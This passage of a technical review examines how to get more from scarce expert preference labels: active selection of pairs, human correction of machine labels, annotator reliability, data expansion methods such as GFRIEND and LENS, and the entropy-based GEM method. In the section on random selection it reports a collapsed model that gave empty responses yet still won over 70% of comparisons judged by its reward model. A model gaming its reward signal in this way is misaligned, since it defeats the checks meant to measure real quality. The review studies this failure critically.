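Some of the conflict arises because the labels serve different purposes. A reward model has to rank answers of similar quality, so it needs to learn the boundary between better and worse ones. DPO may benefit more from a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one.

The size of the adjustment doesn't fully explain why large gaps help DPO. If predictions of 99% were right 99% of the time, the average scale of the adjustment would be about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for an even pair. The predictions would have to be wrong more than half the time for the average to exceed 0.5. A likelier explanation is that pairs with large predicted gaps tend to contain answers that really differ, and the labeller judges them more reliably.

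Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 language models answer each question, which gives 435 possible pairs of answers, and compared ways of choosing one pair per question for a language model to label. They then used each set of labels to train both an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and a separate reward model.

| How the pair was chosen | Average gain of the DPO model on four benchmarks | Gain of the reward model on its benchmark |
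|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Answers from a 32B and a 0.6B model, with the larger assumed better | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For DPO, pairs with a large gap were clearly better than uncertain ones, and training on 5,000 to 10,000 of them gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs. The savings were much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset. Random selection also worked well for reward models, and its difference from selecting the most uncertain pairs was within the noise. But DeltaUCB gave the best reward model too, so it is too simple to say that large gaps are best for DPO and near-ties are best for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers of very different quality to every question,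 while Zhao and Jun chose which existing pairs to label. This difference may matter as much as the training method.

The method in the last row of the table used no labels, yet it gave the highest DPO score, though mostly because of one benchmark. If the most useful pairs for DPO are those in which one answer is plainly better, a doctor's judgement may add little to them. A larger model isn't always right about medicine, and the method produced by far the worst reward model. Still, it makes sense to get the clear-cut pairs from a cheap source and keep the experts for pairs that source might get wrong.

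### Avoiding a hundred versions of the same question

A selection rule scores all the pairs before the experts label any of the batch. If the reward model's predictions about warfarin are uncertain, a hundred pairs about warfarin may all score highly, even though labeling the first few would have made labeling the rest unnecessary.

Melo and colleagues found this problem in a set of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, which covered only some 14,000 different posts. When they selected by removable uncertainty alone, only about 70% of the posts in each batch were distinct, and the rule did no better than random choice. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for variety:

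score = removable uncertainty + β × novelty of the prompt

The method measures a prompt's novelty by counting how many already selected prompts have similar last-layer activations in the language model. It updates this count after every pick, so choosing one warfarin question immediately lowers the score of the others without retraining in the middle of a batch.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same quality of prediction on Reddit summaries. When Melo and colleagues tested the reward models on news summaries, which were absent from the training labels, the reduction was 68%. On Reddit, the reduction stayed at 31% to 33% when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter base model with ones of 70 and 140 billion. This is some of the best evidence for active selection because the labels came from people.

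However, part of the saving probably comes from avoiding repeated posts. The Reddit set had between six and seven comparisons per post, and a hospital that collects one pair per question would have fewer duplicates. Melo and colleagues point out that the novelty bonus can also favor garbled prompts, because they may look unlike everything else. Someone should look through the selected questions before paying a cardiologist to answer them.

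### Random choice is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against active selection. They tested a version of Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which chooses prompts by text entropy and pairs by reward gap, on newer models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. The labels came from three reward models of varying quality and from models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Runs differed only in the labeller and in how pairs were chosen.

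Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random choice. On harmlessness, Oh and colleagues report results for twelve combinations of model and labeller, each averaged over three runs. Active selection had the higher win rate in six and random choice in the other six. With GPT-5 mini as the labeller, random choice did better for all three models, and the difference was large for Qwen3-1.7B (85% to 66%).

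Oh and colleagues think that modern models learn most of what they need in pretraining, so almost any varied set of pairs will improve them. The model also writes new answers throughout training, so random pairs stay relevant to its current mistakes. If Oh and colleagues are right, the gains that Muldrew and colleagues saw may be limited to older, weaker models.

Active selection did seem to prevent some severe failures. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs with one of the weaker reward models, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 12 percentage points on average. The drop varied greatly between runs because some of them collapsed. With active selection, the average loss was 0.4 points. A model can collapse and still have a high win rate. In one case, Gemma-2B gave an empty response to all 16 test prompts after 500 training steps, yet its win rate against the starting model, as judged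 by the reward model, was still above 70%. The protection was much weaker or absent for the other models when the labeller was good.

It also took about 20 times as long. Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The extra time is a serious drawback when another model supplies the labels for a fraction of a cent, but it matters much less when experts supply them. Even if the processor cost $10 an hour, the extra three minutes would add about 50 cents, or 2% of the price of a single $25 label.

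The study has several limitations as evidence about expert labels. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their results aren't direct evidence against BAL-PM or Zhao and Jun's method. They used no model above 7 billion parameters and no medical or legal questions. The same kinds of judges supplied the labels and computed the win rates. And because the study had 10,000 examples to draw on, it provides little evidence about a team that can afford only 300 labels, for which each choice matters more. Still, the results put the burden of proof on advocates of active selection, and any team that tries it should also run random selection for comparison.

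### Sending only the hard cases to people

Another way to save expert time is to let a language model label everything and have people correct the labels that are probably wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did this in five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, following a description of the task and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, and the pairs are sorted by how strongly it agrees with the label each one received.
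3. Labels with strong agreement stay as they are. Where the reward model strongly favours the answer that GPT-4o rejected, the label is simply reversed.
4. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between, starting next to the reversed ones.
5. The reward model trains again on the trusted labels and several copies of each human label, and the process repeats.

With this approach, the reward model reached 90% accuracy on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, up from GPT-4o's 75%, using human labels for only 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 79% to 88% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. On the Anthropic data, a policy trained with DPO on the resulting labels beat the starting model 58% of the time, slightly more often than a policy trained on human labels for every pair (56%).

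Choosing the right 6% was essential. If GPT-4o is wrong on a quarter of the pairs, human labels for a random 6% will correct only 1.5% of the dataset. Copying the human labels mattered too. When Xu and colleagues used each human label once and kept the doubtful machine labels in the training set, accuracy stayed at about 76% after five rounds, because the other labels far outnumbered the corrections.

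Labelling 6% of 30,000 pairs would take 1,800 labels and cost $45,000 instead of $750,000. But 90% accuracy is surprisingly high for such data. Melo and colleagues put agreement between human labellers in such settings at 60% to 75%. If labellers make errors independently, even a perfect reward model would then match only about 72% to 85% of individual labels. The reference labels were probably much more consistent than those a hospital would get from its doctors.

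A more basic problem is that this method finds inconsistent mistakes more easily than consistent ones. Suppose GPT-4o always favours the answer that recommends an extra scan. The reward model will learn that preference and agree strongly with those labels, so the method will class them as trusted and no doctor will check them. This is a real possibility in medicine, since experts disagreed with GPT-4 on about one in five of the pairs they checked in the UltraMedical test set.

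Xu and colleagues have people check the trusted region, but this covers less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 30 of 30,000 pairs. If 5% of the trusted labels were wrong, a check of 30 pairs would find one or two errors on average, and about a fifth of the time it would find none. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen pairs would be a much better safeguard. *JABER* (2026) deals with the related problem of choosing the next check on an existing label when people and models may share the same bias.

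Asking a model to find its own mistakes has a similar weakness. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o criticised its own labels and people reviewed the ones it flagged. If the critic were perfect, people would need to review 20% of the labels from a labeller with 80% accuracy. In practice the critic missed some errors, but reviewing an extra 10% nearly closed the gap in final performance on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

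It isn't always worth working out which cases are hard. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) includes simulations in which harder questions are less important and cost more to label. In these, splitting human labels evenly came within about 1% of the best possible allocation. A method that learned the allocation from the data had an error 7.2% larger than the even split with 1,000 labels and 1.6% larger with 3,000, because the learning itself uses up labels. Hard medical cases are often the important ones, so this exact situation may be unusual, but a small budget leaves few labels for such learning in any setting.

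Teams can also choose what kind of judgement to collect. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) assigns each item probabilities of getting a more expensive judgement, a cheaper one or none, chosen to minimise the variance of the final estimate while keeping the expected cost within the budget. A hospital could use the same approach to decide when a quick comparison is enough and when to pay a doctor to write out the right answer.

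### Choosing which expert to ask

A cardiologist's label on a heart question should be worth more than a dermatologist's. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability β:

P(annotator prefers A) = σ(β × reward gap)

An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β nearly always picks the better answer. If we combine this with the formula for the information in a label, the information becomes proportional to

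β² × p(1 − p) × (difference in features)²

Take a medical student with β = 1 and a specialist with β = 2. On a near-tie, p is close to 0.5 for both, so the specialist's label carries four times as much information. It is worth paying up to four times as much for it. On a clear pair with a reward gap of 2, the student picks the better answer 88% of the time and the specialist 98%. The first two factors now come to 0.105 for the student and 0.071 for the specialist, so the student's label is actually more informative about the size of the gap. The specialist's choice was too predictable to reveal much. (If all we want to know is which answer is better, the specialist is still the safer choice.)

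This gives a mathematical reason to send close calls to senior experts and clear ones to cheaper annotators. Annotators' reliability also varies by subject, and Liu and colleagues describe a method that accounts for this by selecting the pair and the annotator together. The method needs enough labels from each person to estimate their reliability, which is difficult when the whole budget is 500 labels.

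The reliability model also assumes that all annotators want the same thing and differ only in how consistently they choose it. If their priorities differ, as the psychiatrists' did in Jafari and colleagues' study, the model would treat annotators in the minority as unreliable, and a selection rule based on it would stop selecting them to label cases. Before using such a rule, a team needs to decide whether its experts' disagreements are errors or differences in priorities.

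### When the labellers are doctors or lawyers

None of the six main experiments on selecting preference pairs reports using doctors or lawyers as labellers. Muldrew et al., Melikidze et al. and Oh et al. used language models or reward models as labellers. Zhao and Jun, Melo et al. and Xu et al. used public datasets of everyday conversations and Reddit posts. The reductions in labelling they report may not carry over to a clinic.

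Label noise is the main reason for doubt. When Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label 50 pairs twice, it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, whereas two physicians in the MedSonor evaluation agreed on only about 60% of comparisons. Noise is a particular problem for the reward-gap rule, which relies on labels that contradict a confident model.

Suppose the model is right on 95% of the pairs it is confident about, and an expert is right on 89%, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 15% of these pairs, and the expert will be wrong in 70% of those disagreements. Because these disagreements cause the largest adjustments in training, those adjustments would mostly push the model in the wrong direction. Having a second expert label only the disputed pairs would help. If the second expert agrees with the first, the chance that the model is wrong rises from 30% to about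 78%, and the extra labels add only 15% to the cost. Labeling each pair once is usually a better use of a training budget, but these pairs justify a second label.

A small budget also leaves few labels to select. Test pairs have to be a random sample of the questions the model will face, because accuracy on deliberately difficult or unusual pairs is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use. The first training batch also has to be close to random, because no useful model exists yet to guide the choice. A team with 500 labels might use 100 for testing and 130 for the first batch, which leaves 270. If selection reduced the number of labels needed by a third, as BAL-PM did on Reddit summaries, those 270 would be as useful as about 400 labels chosen without it. At $25 a label, that would save roughly $3,300.

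## How can more training data be made from the labels already collected?

A supervised reward model gets one training example from each label. Data expansion makes several examples from the same label by having a model add material the doctor didn't provide, such as reasons for the choice or slight variations on the two answers. This takes some computing time but doesn't require any more of the doctor's time.

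### Six training pairs from one label

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) use expansion in *GFRIEND* to train a generative reward model. They fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on examples of step-by-step reasoning so that it gives reasons and picks one response. The model then reads a preference pair without its label and writes several judgements of it. They vary the prompt, random seed and sampling temperature so that the judgements differ.

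Suppose the model judges the warfarin pair five times. Two judgements pick A, the doctor's choice, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. The other three pick B because it is clear and practical. The doctor's label sorts the five into two right and three wrong, and pairing every right judgement with every wrong one gives 2 × 3 = 6 training pairs. DPO then makes the right judgement in each pair more likely and the wrong one less likely. (Here DPO compares two judgements of the same answers, not the answers themselves.)

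The six pairs don't all count equally. Zhao and colleagues compute the perplexity of each judgement's text and turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^(−perplexity / τ)

If τ is 5, a perplexity of 2 gives a score of 0.67 and a perplexity of 6 gives 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the first judgement counts as strong and the second as weak. A strong right judgement gets level 2, a weak right one 1, a weak wrong one −1 and a strong wrong one −2. The loss for each pair is the usual DPO loss multiplied by a weight that depends on the two levels, g⁺ and g⁻:

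weight = log(1 + e^(α · |g⁺ − g⁻|))

With α = 1, the weights are as follows.

| Right judgement | Wrong judgement | Difference in level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 4 | 4.02 |
| Strong | Weak | 3 | 3.05 |
| Weak | Strong | 3 | 3.05 |
| Weak | Weak | 2 | 2.13 |

Confident errors therefore get the most correction. If one of the two right judgements and one of the three wrong ones are strong, the two pairs containing the strong wrong judgement have a total weight of 7.07, compared with 5.18 for each weak wrong judgement.

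This assumes that perplexity measures confidence in the verdict, but it measures only how predictable the text was to the model that wrote it. In one example from the paper, the task was to choose between two titles for an article on rural revitalisation. Llama without the reasoning stage picked neither, writing that the choice depended on the article's focus. Its text still scored 0.72, well above the 0.5 threshold that the paper uses for the same example.

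### Labels that produce no pairs

The number of pairs depends on how often the model is right about a case. If it writes n judgements and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of pairs is

n(n − 1) · p(1 − p)

| Chance that a judgement is right | Average number of pairs from five judgements | Chance of getting no pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 95% |
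| 10% | 1.8 | 59% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 95% |

Wasting a label hardly matters when the model is nearly always right, but it is a real loss in the top row, where the model is nearly always wrong. If the model almost always overlooks a rare drug interaction, for example, the doctor's label on that pair is among the most useful in the set. GFRIEND will probably produce no training data from it, because there is no right judgement to pair with the wrong ones. A team could write more judgements of such cases, or use these labels to train an ordinary reward model alongside the judge.

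Cases on which the model is guessing produce the most pairs. But with only two options, a guess is right half the time, so a judgement that picks A for its length still counts as right if A is the correct choice. Zhao and colleagues argue that when a task needs complex reasoning, judgements that reach the right choice will tend to contain better reasoning, at least over a large number of samples. This is plausible when the model knows the relevant medicine, but when it doesn't, training will reinforce whatever reasons came with the lucky guesses.

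### GFRIEND's medical results

For the medical test, Zhao and colleagues built 3,500 preference pairs from iCliniq, a website where patients consult doctors. They mostly limited the questions to one specialty or disease area. They used 3,000 pairs for training and held back 500. For the general benchmarks, they trained on 3,000 pairs from a public dataset. The table shows how often each model picked the answer marked as better.

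| Model | 500 medical pairs | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFRIEND | 83% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 68% | 46.7% | 44.2% |
| GenRM, a generative reward model | 65% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained | 51% | 62.9% | 66.4% |

Going from 51% to 83% with 3,000 labels is a large improvement. The lead over GPT-4o is much less certain, because two points on 500 pairs is ten pairs, and the sampling error on each figure is about three points either way. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet are also old models, both from the first half of 2024. A hospital that wants to keep its data on its own computers may want a small judge that matches them, but the result is not evidence that it would match a current external judge.

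The comparison with the Bradley–Terry model has a different problem, because that model scored below 50% on the two general benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with three other base models, and the Bradley–Terry version fell below 50% on both benchmarks every time. Bad luck can't explain such a consistent result, so either the training went wrong or the training pairs taught a preference that conflicts with the benchmarks. In both cases the baseline is weak, and a well-trained one might have closed some of the 15-point gap on medical pairs.

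It's also unclear whose preferences the medical judge learned. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MedDialog*, a larger collection that includes iCliniq material, describes the data as conversations between doctors and patients. A conversation contains the doctor's reply but no rejected alternative. Zhao and colleagues don't say where the rejected answers came from or who decided which answer was better. If the accepted answers were the doctors' replies and the rejected ones came from elsewhere, a judge could score well by recognising how doctors on the site write.

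### An ablation that is hard to explain

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 51.6% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 68.5% |
| Several judgements per label, ordinary DPO | 66.2% |
| Weighted DPO without the several judgements | 67.9% |
| Both | 83.9% |

The paper doesn't name the test set, though the figures are close to the medical ones. Neither part alone beat the Bradley–Terry model, but together they added more than 15 points. The third and fifth rows should use the same kind of training pairs and differ only in the weights, and the largest weight is less than twice the smallest. Parts of a method can depend on each other, but it is surprising that such a mild reweighting would raise accuracy by almost 18 points. The paper gives a single figure for each version, with no range over repeated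 runs, so another team should reproduce this result before anyone relies on the weighting.

The paper's appendix gives a proof that the weighted loss still leads to the true preferences as the amount of data grows without limit. This is of little help to a team with 3,000 labels, because it shows only that the weights do no harm when data is unlimited.

### From prototypes to synthetic embeddings

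Other methods change the embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a question and its answer, instead of the text. *Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, Proto-RM, built on GPT-J, a model from 2021. Proto-RM averages the embeddings of similar answers into "prototypes", with separate sets for chosen and rejected answers, and adjusts each answer's embedding towards the nearby prototypes before scoring it. The averaging is meant to keep what similar answers have in common and reduce the effect of quirks in individual examples.

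The gains were small, between 0.4 and 2.3 percentage points. With a fifth of the data, Proto-RM roughly matched an ordinary reward model trained on all of it. On Reddit summaries, for example, they reached 68.7% and 68.9%. But the ordinary model reached 67.5% with a fifth of the data, so most of the labels added little under either method. A fifth of that dataset was 38,768 comparisons, far more than a hospital could get from its doctors.

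*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) goes further and creates new embeddings. Its method, LENS, uses a variational autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder turns an answer's 4,096-number embedding into a probability distribution over a 16-dimensional space, and the decoder turns a point in that space back into 4,096 numbers. The network is trained to reconstruct embeddings accurately and to keep the compressed space smooth, so that nearby points decode to similar embeddings. An extra loss term pushes the preferred and rejected answers apart.

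LENS adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers for answer A, keeps the most plausible of the resulting points and decodes them into embeddings. It does the same for B. If A′ and B′ are the new versions, one label gives four pairs: A with B, A′ with B, A with B′, and A′ with B′. The version of A counts as better in each pair. A small network then learns from these pairs to score embeddings, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

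A′ has no text, so a doctor can't read it to check that it should still be preferred. Compressing 4,096 numbers to 16 could also easily erase the difference between two answers that differ only in a decimal point, because their embeddings may be very similar to begin with.

### How well LENS works

Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs from each of two public datasets, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and the Reddit summaries. Each trained reward model picked the best of 16 answers to every test question, and Skywork, a larger reward model, scored the picks.

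| Method | Helpful and harmless: original data | Expanded eightfold | Reddit summaries: original data | Expanded eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| New answers written by a model, with full fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Noise added directly to the embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The method in the second row labelled its new answers with a reward model trained on more than 100,000 human comparisons. LENS did better despite using far less human judgement. The third row suggests that the autoencoder matters, since adding noise without it barely helped. The amount of noise matters too. On the helpful and harmless data, with fourfold expansion, the score was 1.63 with very little noise, 1.96 at the best setting and 1.51 with too much.

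LENS took 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.2 hours for writing and labelling new answers. At $10 an hour, that saves $48, about the price of two expert labels, so accuracy matters far more than speed when choosing between the methods.

The experiments involved no doctors or lawyers, and the Skywork score is only a substitute for human judgement. In one of the paper's examples, about a Reddit post on whether a housing rule in Portland is a law or a guideline, the expanded reward model picked a summary ending with the stray words "Stuff to do", and Skywork scored it higher than the alternative. GPT-4 also preferred a policy trained on answers picked by LENS, by 61% to 39%, which is encouraging but comes from another model.

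### Two theorems about synthetic pairs

Tao and colleagues support LENS with two theorems. The first concerns whether A′ is still better than B′. Under assumptions about how smoothly the decoder and the ideal reward function behave, it states that with high probability

gap between A′ and B′ ≥ gap between A and B − allowance

The allowance grows with the noise and with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Suppose it equals 1. If the original gap was 3, the new gap is at least 2 and the order stays the same. If the original gap was 0.4, the new one could be as low as −0.6, which would make B′ better than A′ and the synthetic label wrong. So the theorem doesn't guarantee correct synthetic labels for near-ties, which include many of the cases where an expert's opinion is most useful. It also gives no guarantee when the original label is wrong, because the original gap is then negative.

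When checked with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, 93.9% of the synthetic pairs kept their original order and the rest were reversed. If experts are right 89% of the time and the reversals are independent of the experts' mistakes, about 84% of the synthetic labels would be right.

The second theorem is supposed to show that expansion reduces the reward model's error once the original dataset is large enough. For N original pairs expanded k times, the proof arrives at this ratio:

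error bound with expansion / error bound without ≈ √(1/k) + [(k − 1)/k] · ρ · N^(1/2 − p)

The first term shrinks as k grows, which reflects the benefit of more pairs. The second is the penalty for imperfect copies. The paper's estimates put p at 0.26 and imply that ρ is about 0.37. With a very large k, the ratio approaches 0.37 · N^0.24, and expansion improves the bound only if this is below 1, which requires N to be below about 66. The paper's last step reverses the inequality, giving the incorrect condition that N must be above 66. At 1,000 original pairs, the ratio approaches 1.9, so expansion would nearly double the bound.

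The corrected direction makes intuitive sense because, as real labels accumulate, the upper limit on the error from having too few of them falls quickly, while the limit on the error from imperfect copies falls more slowly. But the actual errors may be far below these limits. LENS improved results with 1,000 pairs, and in another test it helped at every size from 100 to 50,000. The theorem doesn't explain why, so the evidence for LENS is experimental.

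### More pairs or more expert information?

Six pairs made from one label still contain only one expert decision. If 11% of 3,000 labels are wrong and each label yields six pairs, about 2,000 of the 18,000 pairs will be wrong. Buying 18,000 separate labels would give the same share of errors, but the errors would be spread over six times as many cases and would tend to cancel out. Wrong labels do extra damage in GFRIEND because if a doctor misreads a dose, the model's confident, correct judgements count as strong errors, and training penalises them most.

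Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, express the limit mathematically. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no computation on a dataset can add information about the source of the data. For a model that learns from an outside signal, they derive

I(X; new model) ≤ I(X; old model) + I(X; signal | old model)

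I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable contains about another. Let X be what doctors prefer and let the signal be their labels. The new judge can contain no more information about doctors' preferences than the old model already contained plus what the labels add. Writing more judgements or copying an embedding doesn't increase either amount.

Expansion can still help, because ordinary training falls well short of this limit. Llama's pretraining text included a great deal about drug interactions, but the model scored only 51% on the medical pairs before it was trained on preference labels. A label on the warfarin pair can train it to use information about bleeding risk when it judges answers, which may also help with questions about aspirin or naproxen. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (2024) reaches a related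 conclusion, that synthetic data get better as they draw more information from the model that generates them. Expansion can't draw out information about an interaction that the model never learned.

Because the doctors' labels decide which judgements are right, GFRIEND also avoids a failure that Li and colleagues describe. In their example, a judge had to work out its own grading criteria and then trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer of the same answers in each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is riskier than GFRIEND. It starts with a small set of human labels, but its model then writes new answers and labels them itself, so its mistakes can feed into the next round.

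### Adding expert knowledge from other sources

A hospital may already have thousands of replies that its doctors wrote to patients. These replies contain expert knowledge even though nobody has compared them with other replies. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPO, a method for using them. SSPO scores the answers in the labelled pairs and finds the threshold that best separates winners from losers. It then treats unlabelled answers above the threshold as winners and those below it as losers. Training relies mainly on the real labels at first and gradually gives more weight to the assigned ones.

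With 611 labelled pairs and about 21,000 unlabelled answers, SSPO raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate on a general benchmark to 26.7%. The best rival method reached 18.2% with the same labels and 19.1% with ten times as many. But with Llama 3 8B, SSPO only matched the best rival when using 611 labels.

Lee and colleagues also ran a medical version with 1,093 labelled pairs, but it provides little evidence about doctors' preferences because GPT-4 supplied the labels, the benchmark questions were general, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers. A hospital that used its own archive would also have to check for good replies on the wrong side of the threshold, since a busy doctor's two-line answer may be correct and still score below a long, polished one.

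Asking the doctor for a sentence of explanation can also add information. It would show whether the doctor chose A for its warning about bleeding or for its advice to call the clinic, which GFRIEND has to infer. Another option is for an expert to correct a list of written criteria that a model has drafted from a few labels.

With any of these methods, a team should set aside its test labels before expanding the rest. If it makes six pairs from every label and then puts a random fifth of all the pairs in the test set, about 74% of the labels will have pairs in both the training and test sets. The judge will have been trained on most of the test answers, so its measured accuracy will be too high.

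## How does entropy-guided preference modelling work, and what did it achieve?

GFRIEND uses the doctor's label to sort a model's judgements into right and wrong ones. In their next method, GEM, Zhao and colleagues dropped that step. GEM has a language model write several answers to each question, with its reasoning, and ranks them by the entropy of the model's token probabilities. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-ranking ones. No expert has to check the answers GEM trains on, so the method depends almost entirely on how good the entropy ranking is. The paper came out in November 2025 and appeared in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

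### Five answers and a score for each

GEM starts with ordinary supervised training. Zhao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on only the answers that annotators had preferred.

The model then gets each question again and writes five new answers, each with a chain of thought. The token entropies cost almost nothing extra, because the model computes the underlying probabilities anyway. GEM combines them into one score per chain:

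S = −H_final + λ · F

H_final is the entropy at the final answer. F, the fork entropy, is the mean entropy of the most uncertain tokens in the chain, and λ is the weight on F.

The first term rewards confidence in the final answer, because models tend to be more confident when that answer is correct. The second term rewards uncertainty during the reasoning that leads to it. Most tokens in a chain of thought are almost fully predictable, but a few determine the direction of the reasoning. After "The main concern here is", for example, the model might continue with "bleeding", "the dose" or "the stomach", and each could lead to different advice. Zhao and colleagues treat high entropy at these points as a sign that the model has explored alternatives instead of jumping to a conclusion.

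In an example with λ set to 0.5, two chains about the patient on warfarin both have a final entropy of 0.1, about that of a model that is 98% sure of one of two options. In the first chain, the model is uncertain about what matters most, and the fork entropy is 1.2, roughly that of a choice among three or four equally likely words. The second chain goes directly to its conclusion and has a fork entropy of 0.2.

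S₁ = −0.1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.5

S₂ = −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0

GEM therefore ranks the first chain higher.

### Why a wrong answer can score higher

The scores don't depend on what the chains recommend. Suppose the first chain considers the dose, the effect on the stomach and the bleeding risk, then confidently recommends ibuprofen with food, while the second goes directly from warfarin to bleeding and advises against ibuprofen. The scores would still be 0.5 and 0.0, so training would push the model towards the dangerous answer. An experienced doctor would probably reason like the second chain, because the interaction is so well known that there is little reason to hesitate.

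High fork entropy may reflect a choice between wordings rather than ideas. A model whose possible answers all give the same advice can still split its probability between "avoid", "skip" and "stay away from", and this raises F just as much as uncertainty about the dose.

A chain's length can also affect its score. Suppose F averages the four most uncertain tokens, and one token in fifty is a fork with an entropy of 2 while the rest have an entropy of 0.1. A 50-token chain then has one fork and an F of about 0.58, while a 200-token chain has four forks and an F of 2. The longer chain would score about 0.7 higher for the same kind of reasoning. Averaging a fixed share of the tokens, such as the top 2%, would remove this effect. The paper mentions both options but doesn't specify which one the experiments used.

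Zhao and colleagues illustrate the score with the question of whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. The baseline model answered that numerous studies had found a link, and scored 0.22. GEM's model reviewed the evidence, mentioned that the original 1998 study had been retracted, and correctly concluded that there is no causal link, scoring 0.67. The researchers explain that the false answer loses points both for its lack of exploration and for being confidently wrong.

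The second half of that explanation doesn't fit the formula, which gives a higher score for confidence at the end whether the answer is true or false. If the false answer ended as confidently as Zhao and colleagues describe, it scored lower only because it had less entropy in the middle. A false answer that first discussed the timing of diagnoses and the ingredients of the vaccine might have scored as well as the true one. The false answer's score of 0.22 is also puzzling, because they describe it as having no exploratory entropy, in which case S could not be above zero.

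### Where the experts' labels enter

The labels enter GEM mainly through the first stage, when the model is trained to imitate the preferred answers. This can change how the model writes and what it is confident about, so it affects the later scores indirectly. But neither the formula for S nor the update that follows contains the preferred or rejected answer, so with the same model, GEM would rank the same five chains in the same order even if the doctors had made the opposite choices.

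Zhao and colleagues describe GEM as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a hidden reward from people's behaviour. That seems generous, because S is a fixed formula and no step fits its weights to the experts' choices.

Zhao and colleagues also used the labels to decide when to stop training. On the medical task, they chose the number of training steps by checking accuracy on the 500 validation pairs, then reported GEM's result on those same pairs.

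Because GEM's score works without labels, a hospital could run it on thousands of patient questions that no doctor has had time to look at. The experiments don't test this, since the questions all come from the labelled pairs.

### From scores to training

The second half of GEM is an algorithm called SEGA, for self-evaluated group advantage. It compares each chain's reward with the average for the same question:

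advantage = reward − average reward of the group

In the simplest version, the reward is S. If five chains score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.5, subtracting their average of 0.1 gives advantages of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.6. SEGA raises the probability of the first three chains and lowers that of the other two, each in proportion to its advantage. Training on only the best and worst chains would ignore the three in between. The group average also replaces PPO's value function, so there is no need to train a second network. Zhao and colleagues report that SEGA's validation accuracy rose more smoothly than DPO's.

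Because the advantages always add up to zero, SEGA raises the probability of at least one chain whenever the scores differ. Even if all five chains recommend ibuprofen to the patient on warfarin, SEGA still raises the probability of the one with the highest score.

SEGA also omits the KL penalty, which normally keeps a policy close to its reference model. For a chain with a negative advantage, the loss falls without limit as the chain's probability approaches zero. Stopping training early is one of the few remaining safeguards. Another is discarding very low-scoring chains before training, which Zhao and colleagues describe as optional.

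Training may also reduce the entropy at forks, which S rewards. Suppose a fork has three equally likely continuations, for an entropy of 1.10. If SEGA raises the probability of one to 80% and leaves the others at 10% each, the entropy falls to 0.64. This won't happen if chains that took the other branches do equally well, because SEGA will then raise their probabilities too. But with only five chains per question, some branches will gain probability by luck. The paper doesn't report fork entropy during training, so it is unclear how much this matters.

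### Does SEGA become DPO when there are two answers?

Zhao and colleagues say that SEGA "collapses to DPO" when a group has only two answers. This would be important because it would give SEGA the same connection to human preferences as DPO, whose loss comes from a model of how people choose between answers.

For this claim they replace S with a different reward, the log-probability of the answer under the model being trained:

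r(a) = β · log π(a)

With two answers, A and B, the average is halfway between the two rewards. The advantage of A is half the gap and the advantage of B is the same number with a minus sign. SEGA therefore raises A relative to B with a strength of

½ · [r(A) − r(B)]

If this is negative, it raises B instead. (Letting the gradient flow through the advantages as well would double the strength but not change its sign.)

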